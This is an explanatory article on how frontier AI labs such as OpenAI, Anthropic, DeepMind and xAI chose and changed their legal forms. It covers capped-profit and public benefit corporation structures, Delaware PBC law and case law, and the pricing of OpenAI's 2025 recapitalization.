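# How frontier AI labs restructure as public benefit and for-profit companies, and what this does to their products

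## Legal forms an AI lab can take, and why labs change them

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI, is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. These labs' main product is the foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. Those companies usually reach the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send it requests. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) describes how customers pay for metered access, typically per token (a word or part of one), and may lose an older version when the lab retires it. The people who direct the lab therefore control prices, permitted uses and retirement dates, and the lab's legal form determines who has the right to choose those people.

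### Control and economic stake

A share in a company normally carries a vote and an economic stake. Enough votes give a shareholder control, meaning the power to appoint and remove directors or to block decisions. The economic stake is a claim on part of the company's profits and of its value if someone buys it. In a simple corporation, a person with 30% of the shares has 30% of the votes and receives 30% of the dividends. A company can separate control from the economic stake by issuing classes of shares with different powers, and AI labs have done this to an unusual degree.

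The size of an investor's stake in an AI lab is a poor guide to that investor's say in what the lab sells. OpenAI's business belongs to OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation overseen by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the present arrangement took effect in October 2025, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Yet the Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. Microsoft had no right to appoint directors, though its claim on profits was slightly larger. Ownership and control are even more separate at Anthropic, where most of the directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company.

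Formal control also has limits. In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, as they were entitled to do. Feldman and colleagues report that 91% of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors behind the firing were leaving. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, uses the term "superstakeholders" for such employees and for partners like Microsoft, which had offered the staff jobs. These are groups that the company depends on and that also hold a large stake in its future profits. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened ordinary shareholders but left these groups unconstrained. The events of 2023 make that a fair criticism of OpenAI, because employees with scarce skills and an economic stake helped reverse, within a week, a decision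 the board had the legal right to make.

### Five forms compared

The table shows the usual arrangement for each form. A company's charter, its founding legal document, can vary many of the details.

| Form | Who appoints directors | Who receives profits | How it can raise money | Labs that have used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Usually the sitting directors; it has no shareholders | Nobody; any surplus goes to the charitable purpose | Donations, loans, donated computing | OpenAI, 2015 to 2019 |
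| Capped-profit company | The board of the parent nonprofit has control | Investors and employees up to a limit; the nonprofit above it | Sale of stakes with limited returns | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 |
| Ordinary corporation | Shareholders | Shareholders | Sale of shares, privately or on a stock market; loans | DeepMind, before 2014 |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Shareholders, unless the charter gives the right to a special class of shares | Shareholders, without a limit | The same as an ordinary corporation | Anthropic; OpenAI Group, since October 2025; xAI, in its early years |
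| Subsidiary of a listed company | The parent company | The parent company | The parent's cash, borrowing and shares | Google DeepMind; xAI, within SpaceX |

For an investor, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is close to an ordinary corporation, with the same kind of shares and no limit on their return. The difference is that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects.

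A lab can also combine forms. OpenAI Group is a PBC under a nonprofit, and Fortune (2025) noted that control by a nonprofit's board would set it apart from other AI companies that had incorporated as PBCs, such as Anthropic. A lab can also drop a form without much notice. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. It is now in the bottom row of the table. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired it by merger, and TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) reconstructs the likely steps from public filings in Nevada. SpaceX formed a temporary company, which merged into xAI's holding company. The holding company survived, so a lab's legal entity can continue even when control of it changes completely. When SpaceX applied to list its shares in May 2026, it described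 xAI as a subsidiary, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026).

### OpenAI from charity to capped profit

OpenAI has used three of these forms in ten years. Its founders chose the first, a nonprofit, partly in reaction to Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI company, in 2014. Altman wrote in 2015 that if someone was going to develop advanced AI, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and proposed that the technology belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit". In its founding statement that December, OpenAI (2015) announced a research organization "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Researchers would publish their work, and any patents would be open to all. Funders including Altman, Musk, Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud business committed $1 billion, although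 OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the first few years.

Much less than $1 billion arrived in cash. OpenAI (2024), in an account of its own history, put cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud companies added computing credits and discounts, including $50 million or more each from Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. The founders had assumed that progress would depend more on the ideas of top researchers than on large computing clusters. Once they concluded that the most advanced AI would need ever more computing power, a charity funded by donations looked too small. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes remarks from 2017 in which Musk spoke of moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or a "C-corp", roughly a benefit corporation or an ordinary one. OpenAI released the remarks during a lawsuit with Musk, so the selection is not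 neutral, but they show that the nonprofit form was in question within two years of the founding.

By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, explaining that no existing legal structure it knew of struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. The design had four main parts:

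- The nonprofit's board controlled the company.
- Every investor and employee signed an agreement that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even at the cost of some or all of their financial stake.
- Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Payouts to investors fell under this rule.
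- Each investor's return had a limit, or cap, and anything above it went to the nonprofit.

The cap limits an investor's return to a fixed multiple of the investment, and the nonprofit receives anything above that limit. The first investors had a 100-fold cap, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. If that stake would be worth $1.5 billion without the cap, the investor receives $1 billion and the nonprofit receives $0.5 billion. If it would be worth $400 million, the investor receives all of it, a 40-fold return, and the nonprofit receives nothing.

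On the day OpenAI announced the new company, TechCrunch reported that some people doubted it would differ much from other AI startups. Feldman and colleagues quote the *Observer*'s later judgment that the cap on returns was "so high that it might as well not exist". For the earliest investors, that judgment now looks wrong. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. Anyone who had invested when OpenAI was worth $5 billion or less would have reached the 100-fold cap by then, leaving aside dilution from later share sales.

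OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that later investors would have different caps, and that Microsoft was not part of the initial round. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated each cap with the individual investor, and in 2021 Altman put the figure at "single digits now". The press reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. At that rate, a fivefold cap becomes a 31-fold cap after ten years. A cap that grows this fast would limit returns only on an investment that did extremely well, or did well very early.

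The new form also affected what OpenAI made. In 2019 OpenAI said it was purely developing technology, with no products for sale, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. By its own later account, this lasted about a year. To raise more capital in 2020, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before AGI, so it built its first product. Neither the nonprofit's control nor the cap, both already in place, prevented the change. OpenAI's explanation suggests that the cost of computing caused the change and that the 2019 form allowed investors' expectations to influence the company.

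### Why OpenAI gave up the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to restructure again by turning its capped-profit company into a PBC with ordinary shares. Large companies were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at that scale. The PBC would run and control the business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

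Investors had put this demand into their contracts. According to Feldman and colleagues, the money from a funding round in the autumn of 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, later agreed to invest $40 billion, half of which depended on the restructuring and the removal of the cap, as *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports. These terms are good evidence that investors wanted ordinary shares, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could not have raised money without offering them, since Microsoft had invested a total of $13 billion while the caps were in force.

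Altman gave a further reason in a May 2025 letter to staff, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did "in a world of many great AGI companies". The reasoning seems to be that a single winner might make almost unlimited profits, which the public ought to share, whereas competition would limit any one company's profits. But if competition held returns down, they would rarely reach a high cap, so the cap would cost investors little. Investors made its removal a condition, which suggests they thought returns might well reach it, at least at the lower multiples that OpenAI negotiated after the first round.

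Not for Private Gain (April 2025) was the fullest reply. It was an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise OpenAI as a charity. Its signatories included nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Fortune reported. They argued that the purpose of OpenAI's legal form was to limit investors. In 2019, they said, OpenAI foresaw that it would be tempted to put returns ahead of its mission, so it committed itself in advance to limits meant to hold under investor pressure, "regardless of how the world evolves". The signatories also noted that in May 2023 Altman had presented nonprofit control, the profit caps, a majority-independent board and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI to Congress as safeguards of the mission, and they asked why the same provisions had become obstacles to it a year later.

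Much of this dispute depends on whether OpenAI's mission requires OpenAI itself to stay at the frontier. The Charter supports both sides. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, which implies that a limit that drives away capital defeats its own purpose. But the Charter also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build beneficial AGI, and it commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. On that reading, failing to raise enough money might not harm the charity, even though it would be a disaster for the company.

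Investors objected to both the cap on their returns and the nonprofit's control, and OpenAI fully resolved only the first complaint. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* says that investors reportedly balked at nonprofit control after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. In May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The recapitalization of October 2025 (an exchange of existing ownership claims for new ones) removed the cap and kept the nonprofit's right to appoint the board. Investors appear to have cared more about unlimited returns than about control. Nonprofit control may have been easier for them to accept because they had already seen a nonprofit board try to use its power and fail.

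### DeepMind: asking for safeguards after the sale

DeepMind's founders dealt with the cost of computing by selling the whole London lab to Google in 2014 for more than $500 million. A lab with a rich parent doesn't need to court investors. *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (Axios, 2026) says DeepMind gained the one thing OpenAI and Anthropic were still trying to get, "a parent company that prints cash". In exchange, Google got control of DeepMind and the entire economic stake in it.

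The founders reportedly made an independent ethics board a condition of the sale. According to a list by DeepMind researcher Andreas Kirsch, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), the board held one informal meeting in 2015, and the company then effectively abandoned it. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent structure. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal form like those nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* report, Singh (2021) explained in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that such structures made no financial sense for Google, which had paid for the company and was still covering its losses. A board staffed mostly with Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. The negotiations were private, and *DeepMind reportedly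 lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* relies on the same *Journal* report for its account of the same outcome.

Timing explains much of this result. Before a sale, founders can refuse to sign until the contract or charter includes a safeguard that someone outside the buyer's control can enforce. After the sale, the buyer appoints the directors and pays the bills, and the founders have little to bargain with for independence except their willingness to stay. OpenAI's nonprofit was in a stronger position in 2025 because it had never given up legal control and because two attorneys general had the power to object on the public's behalf. Nobody outside Google had a comparable power over DeepMind.

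Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and longtime chief executive, drew a different lesson. "Safety isn't about governance structures", he said, and he decided to put the energy that had gone into the negotiations into "creating real trust" with Google. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance, but Google dropped those exclusions in 2025 and signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2026, despite an open letter against it from more than 600 employees. Hassabis maintains that the principles have not changed, while Kirsch believes that every safeguard promised in 2014 is now gone.

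In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to a new role as chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day control. He reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and does not hold a separate title as head of DeepMind. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the long-standing separation between the lab and its parent was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its research autonomy under the new structure.

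## What a public benefit corporation must do by law

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware created this corporate form in 2013, and its rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the state's General Corporation Law. The rules allow directors to put a stated public benefit ahead of profit but seldom require it, and only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty.

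### The balancing duty

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. A public benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders. Artistic, religious, scientific and technological effects count, so a company could base its stated benefit on almost any useful product.

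Section 365(a) requires the directors to balance three things when they run the company: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. The section doesn't rank or weight them, so a lab's directors could give up a tenth of its revenue for safety, or a thousandth, and describe either as a balance.

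Under Section 365(b), directors who make that judgment satisfy their duty if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this as a statutory version of the business judgment rule, under which courts leave decisions to directors who have informed themselves and have nothing personal to gain. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest, so a founder with a large shareholding in a lab can vote on whether to release a risky model and still be legally disinterested.

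Directors also face little financial risk. A Delaware company's charter can exempt them from damages for careless decisions, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under section 365(c), failing to balance the required interests counts as neither, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise.

The law's requirements are mostly procedural. Directors have to inform themselves about all three interests before they decide. According to *A Strong First Step* (2026), a board that takes the duty seriously would consider every cost and benefit of a decision, not only its effect on profit. The board can still choose profit after doing this and comply with the law.

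The law permits more than it requires. A PBC's directors may turn down a profitable contract solely because it conflicts with the company's stated public benefit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider the interests of other groups "only instrumentally", as a means of increasing stockholders' long-term value. In everyday business this limit is loose, because a board can nearly always argue that a scandal would cost more than a harmful product earns. A PBC's board can drop the product even if it expects no financial gain from doing so.

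### Reports and lawsuits

A PBC must remind stockholders of its status in every notice of a meeting. At least every two years, it must also send them a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has set, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and the board's assessment of success. Section 366 does not require an outside auditor or publication, though a charter can add both requirements.

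Stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance the required interests only if they own enough shares. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a company listed on a national exchange, they must own at least 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. An ordinary derivative suit, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, has no such minimum (Open Casebook, *Public Benefit Corporations*).

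For a frontier lab, these thresholds differ enormously. OpenAI Group, which is unlisted, was worth about $500 billion in October 2025, so a 2% stake was worth $10 billion. Only a few investors hold that much, and they have other ways to influence the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the $2 million threshold now applies there. For a company worth $1 trillion, a listing lowers the minimum from $20 billion to $2 million. Many pension funds and some individuals could meet that, although they would still have to overcome the protection in section 365(b).

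Users and the public have no claim under the statute. Section 365(b) states that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. A person harmed by a chatbot therefore cannot sue under the statute, and neither can a developer whose product stopped working when a lab retired a model. They can still sue under other laws. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI faces several wrongful death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Families could bring similar suits against an ordinary corporation. Only investors can enforce the balancing duty, and on average they have the least to gain from a decision that favours somebody else.

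### A takeover offer far above market value

The clearest legal difference between a PBC and an ordinary corporation appears when someone wants to buy the company. In April 2022 Elon Musk offered $54.20 a share for Twitter, or about $43 billion. The offer was 38% above the market price on April 1, according to Verfassungsblog (2022). *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, on a hypothetical version of this takeover in which Twitter's directors thought Musk was "the wrong guy to police the public square", but his offer was far above their advisers' valuation of the company. Gadinis thinks refusing it would have breached the directors' duties to stockholders.

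This view rests on Delaware's *Revlon* doctrine, from a 1986 case. Once the directors of an ordinary corporation decide to sell control, they must seek the best price reasonably available. They can decline to sell if they have good grounds to think the company is worth more on its own, but in Gadinis's example the advisers have told them it is worth less. Their distrust of the buyer would concern the public's interests, which they can consider only so far as those interests affect stockholders.

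A PBC's directors could refuse a bid from Musk if they believed he wouldn't support the company's mission. Some lawyers call this a "sweet pill", according to Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). On their theory, the balancing duty permits, and may even require, directors to reject a higher bid from such a buyer.

No Delaware court had ruled on the point until 29 July 2026, when the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) gives the facts. MPower was about to fall below the cash balance its lenders required. Two funds that held about $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its stock offered new loans if they could convert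 debt into shares at a discount, which would give them nearly 85% of the company. A committee of three independent directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers and approved the deal without a stockholder vote. Other stockholders sued, claiming the committee had not searched the market properly.

The court dismissed the case. It held that *Revlon*'s duty to get the best price does not bind PBC directors, because it contradicts their duty to balance interests. It left open whether judges should review the sale of a PBC more strictly than an everyday decision, perhaps by asking whether the balance was within a range of reasonableness. The complaint failed either way, because the stockholders needed facts about all three interests to show that the directors were uninformed, and they offered facts only about the price.

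This ruling supports the view that directors may use the sweet pill, but gives little support to the view that they must. The safe harbor protected directors who handed control to two lenders, and the court did not need to decide whether the deal was good for students. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) concludes that an informed and disinterested PBC board with a rational purpose should have significant protection and flexibility. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have used that flexibility to refuse Musk's offer for the sake of public debate, or to accept it after thoroughly discussing the effect on public debate.

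If directors refuse an offer at a 38% premium, stockholders who want it can elect a board that will accept, unless someone else appoints the directors. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation can therefore keep in office a board that investors would replace. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) describes the board majority elected by Anthropic's trust as largely shielded from market pressure for this reason.

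### A profitable product with diffuse harm

The duty is much weaker for product decisions, which are most of the decisions a lab makes. For example, a companion chatbot might earn a good profit and be enjoyed by most users, while a small share become dependent on it and withdraw from friends and family. No single injury would be large, and the harm would be hard to measure. No Delaware court has decided a case like this, so the results below are inferences from section 365 and *Drakes Landing*.

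| What the PBC's board does | Likely result if a stockholder sues | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Studies the harm and withdraws the product | The decision stands | Directors may give up profit for users or for the stated benefit |
| Studies the harm, adds limits and keeps selling | The decision stands | This is an ordinary compromise among the three interests |
| Studies the harm and changes nothing | The decision probably stands | The company earns money and most users get a service they want |
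| Looks at revenue and never asks about harm | The decision is open to challenge | The directors did not inform themselves about all three interests |
| Studies the harm, but the directors have a private financial interest in a supplier | The decision is open to challenge | The directors were not disinterested |

The third row matters most for users. In *Drakes Landing* the court read the "sound judgment" test as a ban on waste, meaning a deal that gives the company essentially nothing in return. A product that makes money can hardly fail that test, so a board that keeps selling one for the profit is protected.

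Even in the situation in the fourth row, a stockholder has only modest power. The plaintiff would need to own enough stock and have specific facts about what the directors failed to consider. To help boards avoid such claims, lawyers such as Greco and Guarnera already recommend recording the discussion of each interest in the minutes. A stockholder who won might only get the board to document its reasons better and decide again to keep selling.

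An ordinary board could also make any of the first three choices if it gave a reason tied to long-term stockholder value. So for a product like this one, PBC status mainly changes the reasons directors can give openly. That may help a director who already wants to withdraw the product, but it puts little pressure on other directors to do so.

### What researchers have found

The best data on PBCs is about who funds them. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, collected data on all 295 Delaware PBCs that received investment between 2013 and 2019. Together they had raised more than $2.5 billion, or about $8.5 million each. The money came from the usual sources, including venture capital firms that invest purely for profit, and funding rounds were slightly smaller than at comparable ordinary companies. PBCs that sold to consumers raised more on average than the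 rest. That fits the suspicion that some founders adopt the form as marketing, though the researchers also considered other explanations.

Dorff and colleagues concluded that PBC status was a secondary factor for investors, and expected the form to remain mostly among small, new companies in the medium term. Frontier labs have since far exceeded the scale that prediction implied. SoftBank alone agreed to put $40 billion into OpenAI. The conclusion about investors fits the labs rather well. OpenAI's investors insisted on removing the profit cap and accepted a PBC in its place, as one would expect if PBC status costs them little. However, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that some stock market investors might value Anthropic lower because it is a PBC.

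*The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2020) examined the charters of the most economically significant PBCs. It found that most stated purposes were too vague to have legal force, or even to help an outsider judge whether the company was keeping to its mission. It also argued that stockholders keep ultimate control of a PBC because they elect the directors and can sell their shares. A listed PBC would therefore behave much like any other listed company unless its stockholders wanted something different. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* similarly argues that the statute's default rules undermine the form's value as a commitment.

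Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite Etsy, the online marketplace, which held a private "B Corp" certification and said it intended to become a PBC. After missing its earnings targets and coming under pressure from activist investors, it gave up both the certification and the plan. Because Etsy never became a PBC, its case is evidence of how strong investor pressure can be, but not of how well the statute resists it. In 2020 only three PBCs had listed shares, so there was little direct evidence. By 2026 nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs had listed or planned to, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

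The argument from stockholder control applies less well to OpenAI Group and Anthropic, where investors do not elect most of the directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, examines this kind of company. According to Fortune's article on their work, only three for-profit companies have ever let guardians of a mission override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The arrangement failed at Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's board had a crisis in 2023. Fried argues that OpenAI's change to a PBC did not solve the underlying problem. Three companies are too few to establish a failure rate, but their record gives no reason to assume that such an arrangement will be stable.

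This research doesn't settle whether PBCs sell different products from ordinary companies, because Dorff and colleagues measured funding and Fisch and Davidoff Solomon read charters. A study of products would have to compare PBCs with similar ordinary companies facing the same costs and competitors, but there are very few frontier labs.

### Dropping the status: xAI

Delaware once made it harder for a company to become a PBC or stop being one. Section 363 required a two-thirds vote in some cases, as set out in an appendix to a guide from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021). The Delaware General Assembly's original act also gave stockholders appraisal rights when a company became a PBC, so those who objected could demand a court-determined price for their shares. Amendments have since removed these provisions, and Section 363 now contains only a ban on mergers between PBCs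 and nonprofit corporations without stock. Since 2020, as Fisch and Davidoff Solomon explain, a board and a simple majority of the outstanding shares have been able to adopt or drop PBC status. The change has also brought in companies such as Veeva Systems, a listed software company that became a PBC in 2021.

xAI's exit took place in Nevada, under a different statute. Musk incorporated the company there in 2023 as a benefit corporation, with the very general purpose of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly assessment by an outsider and a public report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI never published the impact reports expected of such a company, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion.

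In May 2024, while Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI, xAI ended its public benefit status through a filing with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The public learned of the change about 15 months later, when CNBC reported on records found by an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Musk's own lawyer seems not to have known about it, since a May 2025 court filing by the lawyer against OpenAI still described xAI as a public benefit corporation. The advocacy group accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then abandoning it.

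xAI did not take the status back when it merged with X, Musk's social network, in 2025, and it later became part of SpaceX. Gadinis notes that SpaceX's prospectus of June 2026 described a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode in Grok, xAI's chatbot, as giving users "greater flexibility and control". Gadinis connects these features to xAI's reliance on advertising, since a less constrained chatbot holds people's attention for longer.

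There is little evidence that the change of legal form is to blame for these products. While xAI was still a benefit corporation, it launched Grok and apparently ignored its duty to report. A purpose as broad as xAI's is unlikely to have ruled out an "Unhinged" voice. Advertising explains the product choices more directly. Once SpaceX owned all of xAI, it would have been the only stockholder able to complain under a rule like Delaware's.

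### Reading a PBC's charter

Because the statutory minimum is so low, much depends on what a company adds to it. Charters are available to outsiders. A listed company files its charter with the securities regulator, and anyone can request a private company's from the state. Willison (2026) describes how Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's from Delaware that way. A reader should check these points:

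- **Purpose.** Look for a commitment that the company could clearly break. Anthropic's 2021 charter promised advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current purpose in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) is responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Neither version names a test that a product must pass. A specific rule is worth more, such as OpenAI Group's requirement that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions.
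- **Directors' liability.** Check whether the charter makes a failure to balance a breach of loyalty. Section 365(c) allows this, and without it directors will rarely owe damages.
- **Reporting.** See whether the company must report more often than every two years, publish the report and use an outsider's standard. Gadinis considers monitoring Anthropic's weakest point, partly because companies that discover a failure often suppress it.
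- **Amendment vote.** Find the vote needed to reword the purpose or drop PBC status. The default is the board plus a simple majority. Changing who appoints the directors may need a different vote. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found a separate threshold in an earlier charter for changes to the company's trust.
- **Who holds that vote.** Count votes, not shares, and find out who appoints the board that must approve the change. At Anthropic the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, so where a simple majority is enough, they can supply it without any other investor.

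## How OpenAI separated its business from its charity

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025, ten months after it published the first plan. Investors and employees could bargain for themselves over the shares they would get in exchange for their old claims. But the nonprofit holds its property for the public, and a charity's directors may not give that property to investors for less than it is worth. OpenAI therefore had to put a price on the nonprofit's control of the company and its claim on all profits above the caps, although nobody had ever sold these rights.

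### From proposal to completion

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, took the first official step on 9 October 2024, when she opened a review in response to news of a possible conversion, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI did not publish a plan until 27 December. Under that plan, independent financial advisers would value the nonprofit's shares. One of OpenAI's reasons for the change was that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission.

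The proposal gave no value for the nonprofit's shares, which the press put at about $30 billion in January 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculates that this would be 19% of the company at OpenAI's last valuation of $157 billion, or 9% at the $340 billion it was then reportedly seeking.

When OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, it also said the nonprofit would become a large shareholder. In a published letter to staff, Altman called this "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler". But the nonprofit would still lose its claim to profits above the caps, so the price of that claim remained an open question.

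In September OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum with Microsoft. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, more than three times the figure reported in January. The increase came partly from OpenAI's rising valuation and partly from an increase in the nonprofit's percentage.

The last steps took less than three weeks. OpenAI formally notified California of the transaction on 10 and 13 October, and the office of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed to terms dated 27 October. The next day Jennings issued a statement of no objection, Microsoft announced a final agreement, and OpenAI closed the deal.

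The two attorneys general handled the question of price differently. Jennings hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, and made fair treatment of the nonprofit a main subject of the review. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) relies on OpenAI's own assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Bonta's office promised not to object as long as OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material. Neither Jennings's announcement nor the California agreement states the value of the claim the nonprofit gave up.

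### What each party could block

No single official had to license the recapitalization, but several parties could have stopped or delayed it.

| Party | What it could do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's board | Refuse the exchange; California's agreement also depended on its approval | Approved it unanimously |
| Microsoft | Insist on its existing contracts, which covered its profits and its rights to OpenAI's technology | Received ordinary shares and new contract terms |
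| Delaware's attorney general | Go to court on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries | Did not object, in return for commitments on control and safety |
| California's attorney general | Go to court to protect charitable assets held in the state | Did not object, on similar conditions |
| Investors such as SoftBank | Withhold money or, under some contracts, turn it into debt | Received shares without a cap |
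| Elon Musk, as a former donor | Ask a court to undo the deal | Lost at trial in May 2026 |

The board's approval was the weakest of these checks. Its directors negotiated for the charity, but all but one of them would also be directors of the company it was negotiating with. They had independent financial advisers, but OpenAI has not published the advice. The attorneys general were the only parties whose job was to represent the public and who had no interest in the company's share price. The clearest concession they won was the charity's control of the company. Fortune quotes Bonta as saying the concessions would ensure "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose", which concerns how the nonprofit spends its money more than how much it received.

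### Pricing the claim above the caps

Before the exchange, the nonprofit held roughly 2% of the company's equity, according to press reports from 2023, and the right to all profit above the investors' caps. This right works like a call option on the whole company. Valuing it requires the total of all the caps and an estimate of how much OpenAI will eventually pay out. OpenAI has not disclosed the caps, so outsiders have had to guess their total.

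The financial columnist Matt Levine estimated their total at about $272 billion. Zvi Mowshowitz cites this estimate in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* and considers it too low. The table uses the estimate for a hypothetical comparison. Its first column shows the value, in today's money, of everything OpenAI ever pays its owners. The calculation leaves out the old 2%, the new warrant and any later share sales.

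| Total payouts | Old claim: everything above $272 billion | New claim: 26% of everything |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If *V* is the total in billions of dollars, the two claims are equal when *V* − 272 = 0.26*V*, or at about $368 billion. The nonprofit is better off with shares below that total and worse off above it. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the old claim was worth $98 billion more than the new one on these assumptions.

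Uncertainty widens the gap, because the old claim gains when OpenAI does very well but can't fall below zero when it does badly. Suppose OpenAI has an even chance of being worth $100 billion or $900 billion, which still averages $500 billion. The old claim pays nothing in the first case and $628 billion in the second, an average of $314 billion. The 26% stake still averages $130 billion.

The answer also depends heavily on the caps. If they total $272 billion and grow at the reported 20% a year, they would reach about $677 billion in five years, and the break-even point would then be about $915 billion. Under the old structure, each new funding round would also have added capped claims ahead of the nonprofit's.

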